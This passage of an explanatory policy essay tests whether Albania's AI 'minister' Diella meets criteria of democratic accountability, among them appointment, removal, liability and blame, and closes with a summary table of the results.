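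The other dispute is over Diella's face and voice, which are those of the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha had worked on the e-Albania assistant, and in early 2026 she sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the virtual minister without her permission. The government rejects this. Bisha told DW that she had sometimes worried about what her digital double would say, for example in parliament. Her claim is about her rights over her own image and would be much the same if the avatar appeared in an advertisement, so it has little bearing on whether an AI system can hold office.

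### Running the tests

Diella fails the appointment test. The president and parliament approved a government in which Rama is responsible for the software, and the Court has confirmed that nobody made the software a minister. Rama was properly appointed, so the chain from voters reaches him, but it is hard to follow beyond him because the government doesn't seem to have published which version of OpenAI's model Diella uses or who approves changes to it.

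Diella passes the removal test if all that matters is whether somebody can stop it. Rama could have it switched off tomorrow without delaying any tenders, since it awards none. But an official who checks the government's contracts needs protection from the government, and Diella has none. In Balluku's case, a special court suspended the minister from office during the criminal investigation, and Rama asked the Constitutional Court to overturn the suspension. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026) records that in February its judges split and could not reach the five votes required, so the suspension stood. A court could therefore suspend a human minister against the prime minister's wishes, whereas Rama can keep or remove Diella as he likes.

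It is not known whether Diella could give true reasons for a decision. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not explained in detail how the system will oversee tenders, and there is no published decision to audit. Diella's speech in parliament was a video, so nobody could question Diella about it. If Diella does begin to evaluate bids, the government could largely settle whether its reasons are true by keeping every version of the model and letting a losing bidder have its bid evaluated again with one fact changed.

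Diella fails the liability test because it owns nothing and has no legal responsibility. But Albania's constitution entitles people to compensation when state bodies harm them unlawfully, so a company that wrongly lost a contract could still claim against the state. Bisha likewise sued the government rather than the avatar.

Diella also fails the test of a shared stake, because it pays no taxes and doesn't use public roads. Rama would call this an advantage, since Diella has no stake of its own in who wins a contract, but the people around it may have one. AKSHI, the agency that maintains Diella, buys computer systems through tenders, and Diella would evaluate those too if it evaluated all public tenders. Microsoft and OpenAI might also want Albanian contracts. Another body would have to handle these tenders, and the government doesn't appear to have named one.

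It is not known who would take the blame for a bad contract, because there hasn't been one yet. Rama has accepted responsibility in a formal decree, which is more than many ministers do for the software they buy. But he has also presented Diella as an incorruptible colleague with hurt feelings, and people tend to blame a machine more when it seems independent. If Rama used that image to avoid explaining a decision, it would be agency laundering, but there is no evidence that he has done so. Some of the public might also be angry at Bisha, because Diella has her face.

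Diella passes the last test on paper because the decree names a human, Prime Minister Rama. He is easy to identify, and the constitution obliges him to answer questions from members of parliament. He can overrule the system, and he could lose an election. But a prime minister doesn't have time to read the bids for thousands of contracts a year, and the government has not said who would read them for him. In a DW report republished by Vox News, Semanaj argues that a country that builds AI systems must also build institutions to monitor them, which the decree does not do.

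### What is particular to Albania

Some of these results would be the same anywhere. No AI system today, whatever its title, has property or a life in the country it helps to govern. Other courts might not follow Albania's, but most would probably also treat an AI minister as a tool and look for the person responsible for it. The problem of who writes the criteria would also arise in a country with very honest officials, although fewer of them would take advantage of it.

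Other results reflect choices that Rama's government made. It could have published the model's version, its instructions and a list of the tenders the system had worked on. It could have given control of the system to the state auditor or to a committee with opposition members. The two results marked "not known" might then be passes or fails. The criminal investigation also concerns one agency. If the accusations prove true, Albania put the wrong agency in charge of the system, but that would not show that software is bad at comparing bids.

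Diella's lack of a track record isn't evidence against using AI in procurement either, because nobody has published a test of how well it evaluates tenders, and a chatbot from early 2025 is a poor guide to what current models can do. A capable model could compare every tender in the country and flag those with odd scoring weights or requirements that only one company could meet. It could report these to prosecutors and the public without being a minister. That would probably do more against corruption than making Diella a minister has, and human officials would remain answerable for each contract.

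As of autumn 2026, the results are:

| Test | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Fail | The decrees gave a duty to Rama, and the Court ruled that Diella holds no constitutional office |
| Removal | Pass for switching it off, fail for independence | Rama can stop or change it whenever he likes |
| Reasons | Not known | The government promises audits but has published no decision to audit |
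| Liability | Fail | Diella has no property or legal responsibility, so victims would have to pursue the state |
| Shared stake | Fail | Its decisions can't affect it, while the people who run it may have interests of their own |
| Blame | Not known | Rama has accepted responsibility, but no disputed contract has tested this |
| Named human | Pass on paper | The decree names Rama, but nobody has said who would check each tender |
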